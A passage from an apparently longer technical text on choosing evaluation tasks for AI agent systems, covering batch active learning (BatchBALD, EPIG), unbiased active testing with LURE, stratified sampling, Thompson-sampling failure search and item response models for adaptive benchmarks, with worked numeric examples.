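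On ordinary MNIST the difference was smaller. With batches of ten, BatchBALD needed 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy and BALD needed 250. BatchBALD also came close to the accuracy of choosing images one at a time. On EMNIST, which adds letters for a total of 47 classes, BALD did no better than random choice even with batches of five, and BatchBALD beat both. On the harder CINIC-10 photographs, BatchBALD reached 59% accuracy with 1,170 labels, 12% fewer than the 1,330 BALD needed.

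These experiments show that joint scoring avoids wasting labels when a pool contains near-copies. They measure how well a classifier learns, so the size of the savings does not carry over to estimating an agent system's success rate.

Later work mostly tried to reduce the computation needed to choose batches. Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning*, draw the batch at random, giving candidates with higher BALD scores a higher chance. On the MNIST pool with copies, this did almost as well as BatchBALD, and choosing ten images from 10,000 took 0.2 seconds instead of 566. They concluded that there is no reason in practice to take the top scores, but Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, still label the ten highest-scoring examples in each round. An evaluator whose rollouts take hours has little reason to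 give up joint scoring to save nine minutes of computation. Random draws also avoid overlap only by luck. With the four tasks in the example and chances proportional to their scores, a batch of two would still contain both repairs 49% of the time.

*Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) makes batches of hundreds feasible by adding up the candidates' individual scores and subtracting the overlap between each pair. This subtracts too much when many tasks are alike. Three runs of task A have a true joint gain of 0.862 bits but would score only 0.633, less than the 0.742 for two runs.

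Ober, Diethe and colleagues (2025) object in *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* that BatchBALD can still choose the same point twice when outcomes are noisy. Their alternative is based on how the predicted probabilities vary together and ignores the noise in individual outcomes. It was faster and more accurate than BatchBALD on a set of small photographs. The objection is weaker for agent evaluation, because a second rollout of the same task gives new information. If the only candidates were task A again and the simple edit C, the evaluator would be right to repeat A.

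### What waiting for outcomes buys

Waiting for an outcome helps only if that outcome changes which task the evaluator would run next. For example, suppose an evaluator has 15 tasks in order of difficulty and a system that solves every task up to some level and none above it, with all 16 possible levels equally likely. Each rollout takes two hours and costs $3.26, the median for SWE-bench Verified.

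| Schedule | Rollouts needed to find the level | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, halving the range each time | 4 | 8 hours | $13 |
| Two rounds of three | 6 | 4 hours | $20 |
| All at once | 15 | 2 hours | $49 |

Choosing tasks in two rounds gets most of the saving in this example. Real outcomes are noisy, so a single failure rules out much less and waiting for results helps less.

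Measurements on agents are consistent with this. Johnson and Helm estimated scores on SWE-bench Verified with an item response model, which predicts success from a system's ability and from each task's difficulty and discrimination (how sharply the task separates more able systems from less able ones). The average error was 3.4 percentage points with 20 tasks chosen one at a time, compared with 4.8 with 20 random tasks. This comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from waiting for each result before choosing the next task, and how much came from choosing informative tasks, which could also be done in a batch.

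She and Lin come closer to separating them in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026). They replayed 287 recorded runs of a data-analysis agent at Meta on a 519-question benchmark. With 200 questions, the average error was 1.79 points for random choice and 1.40 for a fixed subset that covered the range of difficulty. Choosing one question at a time gave an error of 1.37 points with a model that assigns each run a single ability, and 1.03 with a model that allows several. With the single-ability model, then, waiting for each result before choosing the next question was barely better than using the fixed subset. With only 50 questions, it was worse than random choice, at 6.46 points against 4.41. She and Lin deployed the fixed subsets because their evaluation system runs questions in parallel, and because developers can compare two versions of the agent question by question only if both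 answered the same ones. Ling and colleagues raise the same difficulty about adaptive tests in general.

Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni (2019), in *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity*, prove that when choosing k of n candidates, a number of rounds proportional to log n × log k is enough to achieve almost the same 63% of the best one-at-a-time policy's expected gain. Batches of a fixed size can do far worse. The proof assumes that a candidate's expected gain never rises as outcomes arrive, but expected information gain sometimes does. The evaluator who was 95% sure that a weak system was strong expected 0.115 bits from task A, but after one failure she would expect 0.471 bits from running it again. The theorem is therefore a reason to try a few rounds, but it doesn't guarantee how well they will work when tasks are chosen by information gain.

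Waiting for results before choosing more tasks can be more valuable when failures are rare, since one failure may show where to look for others. *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (2018) constructs cases in which the loss from batching grows almost in proportion to the batch size. Common failures are easier to find in a single batch. In *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), a language model judged the difficulty of tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder software benchmark, before any rollout. GPT-5 failed 91.7% of the tasks selected using these judgments and 64.5% of a random sample of the same size.

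### Tasks that share a repository or a website

Software tasks from one repository can run in parallel because each rollout gets its own copy of the code. Setting them up together also takes fewer resources. *SWE-Replay* (2026) describes a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, with many tasks from Django, that needs 5 GB of storage instead of 130 GB. But tasks from one repository are also likely to test similar skills, so the batch that takes the fewest resources to set up may be one of the most repetitive. A mixed schedule suits this case, with a first round that runs a few tasks from every repository and a second that concentrates on the repositories where the system's ability is still unclear.

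Web tasks limit how many rollouts can run in parallel, because one rollout can change a page that another is using. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) notes that WebArena's simulated sites need a reset before each new agent evaluation, whereas WorkArena is designed to keep rollouts from interfering with each other. *Surfer 2* (2025) calls running WebArena in parallel at large scale impractical. If an evaluator can run only two rollouts at a time, choosing tasks one by one at most doubles her total time, and she may well accept that for better choices. On WorkArena, where she could run many rollouts at once, choosing one by one would slow her down much more.

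She can also start a new task whenever one rollout ends, instead of waiting for the whole round to finish. She updates her probabilities and picks the task that adds most to the joint score of the tasks still running. This keeps every machine busy when some rollouts take minutes and others take hours.

*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) points out that agent systems that carry memory from one task to the next have to finish each task before starting another, so choosing tasks one at a time loses no parallelism. But the choice of tasks also changes the system. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) tests for this effect by measuring whether earlier tasks help with later ones, using sequences such as 22 issues from the xarray repository. If they do, a system's chance of success on a task depends on what it ran before, and a surrogate with one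 fixed ability per system will model the outcomes incorrectly. The evaluator can still run tasks in parallel batches if she clears the memory before every rollout, but she is then measuring the system without what it would have learned.

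## Deciding what the information should be about

Expected information gain measures how much a rollout is expected to reduce uncertainty about θ, the unknown in the surrogate model. So far, θ has been what the evaluator wanted to know, such as whether a system is weak or strong. More often, she wants to predict how the system will do on other tasks, estimate its success rate, find its failures or identify the best of several systems. A rollout can remove a lot of uncertainty about θ without helping with any of these goals.

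Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, and 499 of them are repair tasks like task A, which a strong system solves 90% of the time and a weak one 10%. The last task is to recover the text of a file saved by an obscure 1980s word processor, and a system succeeds if and only if it knows the file format. The evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that the system knows the format, and she considers this unrelated to its skill at repair. If θ covers both repair skill and knowledge of the format, the file task has a BALD score of 1 bit, compared with 0.531 for a repair task, so she would run the file task first. She would learn the result of one task out of 500, which wouldn't help her predict the other 499.

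### Information about predictions

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose a score that measures information about predictions instead of parameters, the expected predictive information gain (EPIG):

EPIG(x) = average over x\* of { H[y\* | x\*] − Σ_y p(y | x) H[y\* | x\*, x, y] }.

Here x\* is a task drawn at random from those the evaluator cares about, and y\* is its outcome. The expression in braces is how much she expects running x to reduce her uncertainty about y\*. It equals the mutual information between the outcomes of x and x\*, so she can compute it from the surrogate's joint predictions without refitting.

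In the example, she is initially 50–50 about any given repair. If the system passes one repair, her probability that it is strong rises to 90%, and her predicted chance that it passes the next repair rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The entropy of that prediction is 0.68 bits. It is the same after a failure, so the expected drop from 1 bit is 0.32 bits. The file task removes one bit of uncertainty about its own result and none about the repairs, which averages out to 1/500 = 0.002 bits. The EPIG of a repair is therefore 160 times that of the file task.

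The 0.32 bits is the same overlap that reduced the value of a second run of task A from 0.531 bits to 0.211. Overlap between tasks in a batch is redundant when the evaluator wants to learn about θ, but when she wants to predict results on tasks she won't run, running a task helps only if it overlaps with those tasks.

Bickford Smith and colleagues use an example to show how far the two scores can diverge. The unknown is a smooth curve, and each measurement gives its height at one point plus noise. Heights a distance d apart have a correlation of exp(−d²), so distant points are practically unrelated. Only the stretch between 0 and 1 matters, but the measurements are at the M points M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M². Each measurement provides half a bit about the curve, and the points are so far apart that this information hardly overlaps, so the total is about M/2 bits. With M = 10, the total is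 about 5 bits, yet even the nearest measurement has a correlation below 10⁻³⁵ with any height in the stretch. As M grows, the information about the curve goes to infinity while the information about the stretch goes to zero.

In a less contrived experiment, a classifier was trained to separate two classes of points on a plane using 50 labels, each giving a point's correct class. The larger the pool that BALD could choose from, the less accurate the classifier became. With 100,000 candidates, BALD did far worse than random choice, while EPIG did well. The pool came from the same distribution as the test points, so a mismatch between them can't explain the result. A larger pool contains more extreme points, and BALD favours them because the model has learned least about them. On images of digits, EPIG's advantage was greatest when the pool held all ten digits but the task was only to tell ones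 from sevens.

A hand-picked benchmark of 50 tasks probably contains few oddities, but a pool of 50,000 tasks from a company's logs will include garbled requests, half-finished tests and calls to tools that no longer exist. A surrogate flexible enough to treat each of these as a separate unknown will give some of them high BALD scores, and collecting more logs will make the choice of tasks worse. Deleting unusual tasks beforehand is risky, because an odd task can share a skill with common ones. For example, a repair in a programming language the company never uses may still be good evidence of how well the system finds bugs.

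The evaluator has to say which tasks she cares about. This is easy for a fixed benchmark, because she can average over its task list, and MacKay proposed a criterion of this kind in 1992. If she cares about future customers, she needs a sample of realistic requests, but she doesn't have to run them. For example, a hospital that cannot release patient records for testing could use EPIG to pick the artificial tasks whose outcomes best predict performance on the real ones. If she has no better sample, she can draw the target tasks from the pool itself. This worked nearly as well in Bickford Smith and colleagues' digit experiments, even when the pool was mostly irrelevant.

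EPIG still depends on a surrogate that represents which tasks are related. If the surrogate describes each system by a single ability, every informative task is informative about all the others, and the two scores will tend to agree. Such a surrogate would also treat the file task as evidence about repairs, and computing EPIG would not reveal that mistake.

### Why hard tasks distort the average

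An evaluator who wants an agent's success rate on a whole benchmark does not need a good prediction for every task, because errors on individual tasks can cancel. But she does need to estimate that rate from the tasks she ran. Averaging their outcomes works if the tasks were a random sample, but the result can be far off if she selected them deliberately.

In *Evaluating More with Less*, GPT 5.2 Codex solved 364 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (72.8%), but only 47% of the 100 tasks that a language model had rated hardest across several kinds of difficulty. Across 13 systems, estimating the full benchmark score from the 100 hardest tasks gave a median error of 25.8 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for 100 random tasks. With the hardest half of the benchmark, the error was still 11.2 points, compared with 1.6 for a random half.

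Choosing tasks by information gain causes a similar distortion, though its direction depends on the benchmark. The simple edit C had a low score because nearly every system passes it. Leaving out many such tasks makes the benchmark average too low, and leaving out many tasks that nearly every system fails makes it too high.

### Correcting the average with LURE

The remedy in *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) is to choose tasks by a weighted lottery and then undo the effect of the weights. The correction, called the levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE), comes from *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021). "Risk" means the average loss, which is the failure rate if each failure has a loss of 1 and each success has a loss of 0.

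Suppose the system fails two of four tasks, and the evaluator can run only one rollout. She has a guess about which tasks are hard and gives those a higher chance of being selected.

| Task | Loss | Chance of selection | Weight | Corrected estimate if drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0 |

She draws a failure 80% of the time, so the uncorrected estimate averages 0.8, although the true failure rate is 0.5. The correction divides each loss by four times the task's chance of selection. A task with a chance of 0.4 is more likely to be drawn than if all tasks had equal chances, so its loss counts for less. The corrected estimate is 0.625 with probability 0.8 and zero otherwise, which averages 0.5.

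With the lottery that favours hard tasks, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.625 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.25. An equal lottery would give an estimate of 0 or 1 with equal probability, which also averages 0.5 but has a standard deviation of 0.5, twice as large.

For M draws without replacement from N tasks, the weight of the m-th draw is

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1),

where q_m is the chance that the chosen task had at that draw. The estimate is the average of the M weighted losses. Since N − m + 1 tasks remain at draw m, an equal lottery makes (N − m + 1) q_m equal to 1 and every weight equal to 1, so the formula reduces to the plain average. The fraction (N − M)/(N − m) weakens the correction as the sample covers more of the pool. With two draws from the four tasks, and the same relative chances among the tasks that remain, the standard deviation is 0.14, compared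 with 0.29 for two tasks drawn at random.

The estimate is right on average whatever the selection chances are, but it is precise only if they are well chosen. Suppose the evaluator mistakes the hard tasks for easy ones and the easy tasks for hard ones, and so gives the two failing tasks chances of 0.1 each. The corrected estimate is then 2.5 with probability 0.2 and zero otherwise. It still averages 0.5, but its standard deviation is 1.0, twice what it would be if every task had an equal chance.

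### Why every task needs a chance

LURE divides by the chance of selection, so every task must have a nonzero chance of being selected, and the evaluator must know that chance. The usual BALD procedure fails this requirement because it always runs the task with the highest score, which gives that task a chance of 1 and all the others a chance of 0 at each step. If a rule never selects 50 of the 500 tasks, and the system would fail 20 of those 50, the estimated failure rate is 20/500 = 4 percentage points too low on average, even with LURE's correction.

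Farquhar and colleagues describe two ways to turn such a rule into a lottery. One uses a softmax to convert the scores into chances, so that a higher score gives a higher chance. The other runs the top-scoring task most of the time and an equal lottery the rest of the time. Both remove the bias, but they can leave a very imprecise estimate. Suppose the evaluator runs the top-scoring task 90% of the time and otherwise draws from all 500 with equal chances. Every other task then has a chance of 0.0002 and, for a single draw, a weight of 10, while the top task has a weight of 0.002. Most rollouts therefore go to tasks that barely affect the estimate. If the system fails 40% of the tasks, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 2.0, four times that of an equal lottery.

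### Which chances to use

When losses are fixed, the ideal lottery gives each task a chance proportional to its loss. In the four-task example, each failing task would have a chance of 0.5 and a weight of 0.5, and a single draw would always give the correct answer. No one knows the losses beforehand, so Kossen and colleagues predict them with a surrogate model and make each task's chance proportional to its predicted loss. They also set a minimum chance for every task, which limits the damage when the surrogate is wrong.

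The experiments used image classifiers. Running the classifier took little compute, so the main expense was labeling images with their correct class. The surrogate was an ensemble of networks similar to the one under test. Active testing matched the precision of random choice with about a quarter as many labels on two simpler datasets, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

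A surrogate that makes the same mistakes as the system under test is much less useful, because it predicts no loss where both are confidently wrong. In an experiment with only 250 training images, choosing by a standard network's own uncertainty worked worse than choosing at random. The best surrogate was a random forest, a simpler kind of model that made different mistakes.

Kossen and colleagues also tried setting the chances from mutual information, the quantity BALD uses. This did worse than using the entropy of the prediction, whereas Houlsby and colleagues found the opposite for noisy training data. BALD leaves out uncertainty that comes from noise, but a failure caused by noise affects an average score as much as any other failure.

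An evaluator who is sure that any system passes task B half the time, because its website is unreliable, learns nothing about the success rate by running it. She could write down 0.5 without a run. But LURE uses only observed outcomes, not her beliefs, so task B must be selected often enough to contribute its share of failures. If she gives it a tiny chance of selection because its BALD score is zero, LURE gives the occasional failure an enormous weight.

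Noise also changes which lottery is best. Suppose one task fails 90% of the time and another fails 10% of the time, so the true failure rate is 0.5. Chances proportional to expected loss would be 0.9 and 0.1. A failure on the hard task would then count as 0.56 and one on the easy task as 5, and the standard deviation of a single draw would be 0.5. An equal lottery has the same standard deviation. In general, for a single pass-or-fail draw, chances proportional to the failure probability never improve on an equal lottery unless some tasks cannot fail. The standard deviation is lowest when the chances are proportional to the square root of the failure probability. In this example, those chances are 0.75 and 0.25, and the standard deviation is 0.39. An evaluator of agent systems should therefore favour hard tasks less strongly than under the rule for fixed losses.

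### From image classifiers to language models

For large language models, training an ensemble of surrogates would often cost more than it saves. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) makes the surrogate much cheaper by giving a language model a few labelled examples in its prompt and never updating it afterwards. The surrogate could be a tenth of the size of the model under test. On four text-classification datasets, with Llama 2 models as both surrogates and targets, the method reduced estimation error by a median of 32% compared with random choice.

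Those experiments, like the ones on images, treated the reference answers as the expensive part. On agent benchmarks, the reference answers usually exist already and the rollouts are expensive. Berrada and colleagues tested a version for this situation. It sets each item's chance of selection by the surrogate's loss on the known answer, and runs the target model only on the selected items. It beat random selection on three of four datasets and roughly matched it on the other. This is the closest of their experiments to agent evaluation, although each item was still a short text to classify, not a multi-step task.

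Berrada and colleagues' one clear failure was on a collection of film reviews, where a strong surrogate produced worse estimates than random choice. They looked at 136 reviews on which the target model had an unusually high loss and found that 67% had the wrong reference answer. Removing all 136 fixed the problem. The same could happen in an agent benchmark with a repair task whose tests reject correct repairs. The surrogate would predict an easy pass and give the task a low chance of selection, and if it were selected, the false failure would count several times over.

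An evaluator normally runs active testing only once, so she can't see how much the estimate would vary from run to run. Berrada and colleagues suggest resampling the weighted losses many times and measuring how much their average changes. Their nominal 95% intervals for the size of the error contained the actual error 88% of the time. The method was least accurate with fewer than 100 labels, a range that includes many agent evaluations.

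Results on tasks where the model writes out an answer are less encouraging. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that an adapted version of LURE did not beat random choice on any of four question-answering benchmarks. They first suspected the measure of uncertainty, because a model can word the same answer in many ways and appear uncertain when it isn't. They switched to semantic entropy, which groups a surrogate's sampled answers by meaning before measuring their spread, but LURE still failed. They attribute this to the weights, which magnify every disagreement between the surrogate and the model under test. *Generative Active Testing* (2026) also reports volatile weights, in its case when a two-stage draw, first of a cluster of questions and then of a question within it, gave some questions a very small chance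 of being chosen.

### Dividing the tasks into groups

Liu and colleagues replaced the individual weights with stratified sampling. The evaluator sorts the tasks into groups by predicted difficulty, draws at random within each group, and weights each group's average by the group's size. If the surrogate misjudges a task, the task goes into the wrong group, but its outcome gets an extreme weight only if that group has received far too few rollouts.

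Suppose a system solves 90% of the 250 easier tasks on a benchmark and 30% of the 250 harder ones, so its overall success rate is 60%. Ignoring the small correction for the finite pool, 50 rollouts on random tasks estimate this rate with a standard error of 6.9 percentage points. Drawing 25 tasks from each group keeps the sample from containing too many easy or hard tasks by luck. This reduces the standard error to 5.5 points, which would otherwise take 80 rollouts on random tasks.

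Running more tasks from groups whose outcomes vary more improves the estimate further. Under Neyman allocation, a group's share of the rollouts is proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its outcomes. In the example, this means 20 easy tasks and 30 hard ones, with a standard error of 5.4 points. The plain average of those outcomes would be 54%, so the evaluator has to weight the two groups equally to get 60%. The extra gain is small here, but it would be larger if the easy group almost never failed.

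Liu and colleagues divided the questions into five groups and estimated how variable each group was from ten answers per question sampled from a smaller model. They needed 15% to 28% fewer labels (reference answers) than random choice would need for the same precision. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 22 labels gave the same precision as 30 chosen at random. On the benchmark they studied most closely, the squared error averaged 16% below that of random choice, and allocating labels by the true variability would have reduced it by only 17%. Better allocation could therefore add little, and any larger saving would have to come from groups that separate passes from failures more sharply.

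These savings are much smaller than the two- to fourfold savings on images, and none of the experiments ran agents on tasks with many steps. The savings also depend on the surrogate being cheap. Ten surrogate answers to a science question cost little, but ten rollouts of a small agent on a repair task might be expensive.

### Letting the surrogate fill in the rest

An evaluator can have the surrogate predict the loss on every task and report the average prediction, instead of weighting outcomes. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) develops this approach. The chosen tasks are run only to improve the surrogate, so the evaluator doesn't need to choose them at random and can always run the task with the highest score. She can also use what she knows about task B by entering 0.5 as its predicted loss without running it.

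BALD still isn't the best score for this purpose, because it ignores how much each item contributes to the loss. The paper multiplies the terms of the BALD formula by the loss, so that an item scores highly only if the surrogate is uncertain about it and the answer matters to the estimate. In a test on a digit classifier trained without sevens, the new score first selected mostly sevens, then moved on once the surrogate could predict their losses. BALD reduced the error more slowly but eventually caught up. When BALD scores were used as sampling probabilities for LURE instead, the estimate was no better than with random choice.

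With this approach, errors in the surrogate go straight into the reported score. In another of the paper's experiments, a surrogate that had seen none of the test labels gave a more accurate estimate than LURE did with 50. It could do this because it had learned from 40,000 training images of the same kind, far more than anyone has for an agent benchmark. Berrada and colleagues found that the approach usually did significantly worse than LURE with their surrogates, which needed little compute. Checking the surrogate on some random tasks is therefore especially important.

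### Searching for serious failures

An evaluator who wants examples of failure rather than an average doesn't need to correct for preferring tasks that are likely to fail. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury sought to find as many serious failures as possible with a fixed number of rollouts. Their 824 recorded rollouts come from a GPT-4o agent on the 70 airline scenarios, with six to 17 per scenario and a second copy of GPT-4o playing the customer.

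A rule gives each scenario an impact score before any rollout. The score is 5 if the task requires an irreversible action, 4 for a change that involves payment or needs confirmation, 3 for any other change, and 1 for a lookup. A failed rollout scores the scenario's impact, and a successful one scores 0.

They chose scenarios using Thompson sampling, a 1933 method for balancing promising options against uncertain ones. The evaluator keeps a probability distribution over each scenario's failure rate, starting with all rates equally likely. Before each rollout, she draws one random rate from each distribution, multiplies it by the scenario's impact, and runs the scenario with the largest product. She then uses the outcome to update that scenario's distribution.

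Suppose one scenario has an impact of 5 and passed its only rollout, while another has an impact of 4 and failed both of its rollouts. The failure rate drawn for the first averages 1/3, and for the second 3/4, so impact times failure rate averages 1.7 and 3. The evaluator will usually run the second scenario, but the first has the larger product about 18% of the time, so a single lucky pass doesn't rule it out.

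In the full version, a simple statistical model also predicts failures from 17 features of a scenario, such as whether it involves a payment or a change of date. Its prediction counts as much as two rollouts of the scenario, so the evaluator has an estimate even for scenarios she has never run. The table shows the impact-weighted failures found, as a percentage of what someone who knew every outcome in advance could have found.

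| Selection rule | 50 rollouts | 100 rollouts | 300 rollouts | 700 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario in turn | 24.9% | 26.4% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Highest failure rate so far | 66.5% | 76.0% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Highest impact × failure rate so far | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling | 81.8% | 77.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| Thompson sampling with scenario features | 86.1% | 79.7% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

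With 50 rollouts, the full method found about three and a half times as much as running every scenario in turn. Most of that gain doesn't depend on Thompson sampling. A simpler rule, which multiplies the impact by the failure rate so far and occasionally chooses at random, reached 82.1%. The scenario features made a reliable difference only up to 100 rollouts, and Thompson sampling clearly beat the simpler rule only at 300 and 500. By 700 rollouts the recorded failures were running out, and all the adaptive rules did equally well.

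### Why the failures found are not a failure rate

The paper's figures for cost and for failures per dollar imply that about 44 of the 50 rollouts chosen by the full method failed, compared with about 22 of 50 when the scenarios were run in rotation. Using the first number to report the system's failure rate would give 88%, although the system fails about 43% of the time.

Averaging within each scenario first doesn't solve this, because 50 rollouts leave at least 20 of the 70 scenarios untried. A LURE-style correction would not help much either. The evaluator could use simulation to estimate Thompson sampling's chances of selecting each scenario, but some become far too small. If a scenario with an impact of 5 has failed all four of its rollouts, a lookup with an impact of 1 has less than one chance in 3,000 of being selected ahead of it. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a scenario with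 few rollouts is unexamined, not verified as safe.

An evaluator who needs both a failure rate and a list of failures can split her budget. She first runs a random sample and computes the rate from that sample alone. She then uses those outcomes as the starting evidence for her search for failures.

The number of failures also overstates how many different problems the search has found. A scenario that fails five times adds its impact to the total five times, even if the cause is the same each time. Counting every failure makes sense for someone studying how often a dangerous action goes wrong, but a developer looking for bugs to fix would do better with a score that shrinks after the first failure on a scenario.

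Hard tasks tend to take longer, so counting rollouts can also understate the cost of finding failures. In *Evaluating More with Less*, 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks that a language model judged difficult produced a median of 53 failures, compared with 27.4 for random tasks. But they cost $80 to run instead of $45, so failures per dollar rose by only about 9%. On the multilingual version of the benchmark, the tasks judged difficult produced 26 failures for $61 and random tasks produced 19 for $37, so each failure was cheaper to find with random tasks. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury report five times as much impact-weighted discovery per dollar with their method, but they count only the cost of the simulated customer, not the agent.

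Their results also come from replaying old rollouts of one agent. For each of 30 repetitions, they shuffled the recorded outcomes of each scenario and revealed the next one each time a selection rule chose that scenario. This compares the rules fairly, but every repetition uses the same 824 outcomes, so the small differences between repetitions don't show how much the results would vary with another agent or set of scenarios.

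GPT-4o is also far behind the systems of late 2026, and its frequent failures made the search easier. If a newer system failed 2% of its rollouts, 50 random rollouts would produce one failure on average, so at first the search would rely mostly on the impact scores. Those scores can direct rollouts to the scenarios where a failure would do the most harm, but they contain no information about where the system is likely to fail.

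## Using earlier agents' results to test a new one

Results from earlier agent systems show where a new one is likely to fail. The public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified records which of the 500 tasks each submitted system solved. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) collected 166 submissions with 83,000 outcomes and found 27 tasks that none of the systems had solved. An evaluator can fit a surrogate model to outcomes like these, predict a new system's outcome on every task before running any, and then run the tasks with the highest expected information gain.

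### The item response model

The usual surrogate is the item response model, which psychologists developed to compare people who had answered different exam questions. It gives each agent system an ability θ, and each task a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The predicted chance of success is

p = sigmoid(a(θ − b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A system whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. Discrimination determines how quickly that chance changes around that point. On a task with difficulty b = 1 and discrimination a = 1, systems with abilities of 0 and 2 have chances of 27% and 73%. If a = 2, their chances are 12% and 88%, so the task separates them more sharply. Task B, which uses the unreliable website, has a discrimination close to zero.

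A program estimates all these numbers together by searching for the values that make the recorded outcomes most probable. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty would change none of the predictions, so the program also needs an assumption that fixes the scale. Johnson and Helm assume that abilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They also pull the discriminations towards 1, so that a few lucky outcomes can't make a task look extremely informative. The Rasch model is simpler and gives every task the same discrimination.

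When a new system has no results of its own, the evaluator could start from the average ability of earlier systems, but she usually also knows which language model and scaffold it uses. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) treats a system's ability as the sum of a language model part and a scaffold part. If the leaderboard includes the new system's model with another scaffold, and its scaffold with another model, she can predict its ability before running it on any task. Bulut tested this on 36 submissions held out of the fit, and the predicted success rates were off by 7.4 percentage points on average. Averaging the scores of the same model's other submissions did just as well, with an error of 7.2 points.

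Ge and colleagues also predict the difficulty of tasks that no system has attempted. They use a language model to turn each task's issue text, correct patch, tests and repository state into numbers, then fit a linear formula that relates these numbers to the difficulties of older tasks. On all four coding benchmarks they tried, this method predicted outcomes better than each system's average success rate did.

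### Fisher information and expected information gain

Suppose the evaluator estimates a new system's ability at θ = 0, with a standard deviation of s = 0.5, and can choose among three tasks.

| Discrimination a | Difficulty b | Chance of success at θ = 0 | Fisher information | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.045 bits |
| 1 | 2 | 12% | 0.105 | 0.019 bits |
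| 2 | 1 | 12% | 0.42 | 0.076 bits |

Fisher information measures how strongly the chance of success depends on ability, relative to the noise in a single outcome. It is the squared slope of p divided by the variance p(1 − p). In the item response model the slope is a·p(1 − p), so the Fisher information is

I = a²p(1 − p).

To connect this to expected information gain, write p_θ for the chance of success at ability θ and p̄ for the average of those chances over the evaluator's posterior. The BALD formula then becomes

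EIG = average over θ of { p_θ ln(p_θ/p̄) + (1 − p_θ) ln((1 − p_θ)/(1 − p̄)) }.

This uses natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat, which is 1.44 bits. If the posterior is narrow, p_θ differs from p̄ only by a small amount δ, and the expression in braces is approximately δ²/(2p(1 − p)). That small amount is the slope times the distance of θ from its mean, or a·p(1 − p)·(θ − mean). The squared distance averages s², which gives

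EIG ≈ a²p²(1 − p)²s² / (2p(1 − p)) = ½s²·a²p(1 − p) = ½s²I.

The factor ½s² is the same for every task, so the task with the most Fisher information also has the highest BALD score. In the example, the approximation gives 0.052 nats for the task with a = 2, close to the exact gain of 0.054. It overstates the gain when the evaluator knows little. With s = 1, it gives 0.125 nats for the 50% task, while the exact gain is 0.094.

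The best of the three tasks is therefore one that the system will probably fail. Its outcome is easier to predict than that of the 50% task, but it depends much more on ability. Shortcuts that keep only tasks with middling pass rates, such as 30% to 70%, ignore how strongly each outcome depends on ability. But a task whose outcome depends strongly on ability is informative only over a narrow range of abilities. If the system's true ability is −1, the information from the task with a = 2 is only 0.07, while that from the 50% task is still 0.20. An evaluator who is unsure of the system's ability should therefore average the Fisher information over her posterior, as Johnson and Helm do, instead of computing it at her best guess of the ability.

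*Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (2022) derives the same approximation for models with many parameters, and points out that adding up the information of several tasks ignores the overlap between them. With a single ability, the batch with the largest sum is still the best one, because all tasks measure the same thing and none overlaps more than another. The sum does overstate the batch's value, since at s = 1 four tasks with an information of 0.25 each are worth about ½ln(1 + 1) = 0.35 nats together, and addition gives 0.5. Being able to choose a batch by its sum is convenient for running tasks in parallel, but it's a strong assumption about agents that all tasks measure a single ability.

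### The adaptive loop

Adaptive testing repeats four steps: choose a task, run it, update the ability estimate and check whether to stop. For example, suppose that ability can only be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, with prior probabilities of 6%, 24%, 40%, 24% and 6%. The evaluator runs the task with a = 2 and b = 1, which she expects the system to pass with 22% probability. She then updates the five probabilities as she did for weak and strong systems. A pass raises the average ability from 0 to 0.98, so a task with a difficulty near 1 is a good next choice. A failure lowers the average to −0.29, so she would choose an easier task. Johnson and Helm do the same calculation on a fine grid of abilities.

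Readers want a benchmark score, so the ability estimate has to be converted into one. One way is to average the predicted chances of success over all tasks. If the three tasks in the table were the whole benchmark, a system with θ = 0 would have an expected score of 25%, and one with θ = 1 would have 50%. Johnson and Helm instead fit a curve relating the earlier systems' abilities to their official scores, then average the curve over the posterior for the new system's ability.

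The share of chosen tasks that the system passed is again misleading, here because the loop gives strong systems hard tasks and weak systems easy ones. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Johnson and Helm found that the success rate on 20 adaptively chosen tasks missed the true score by 13.2 points on average, compared with 7.3 points for 20 random tasks. Using the same 20 adaptive outcomes in the item response model reduced the error to 3.9 points. The model corrects for how the tasks were chosen, as weighting did in LURE, but its estimates aren't guaranteed to be right on average because they depend on how accurate the fitted difficulties are.

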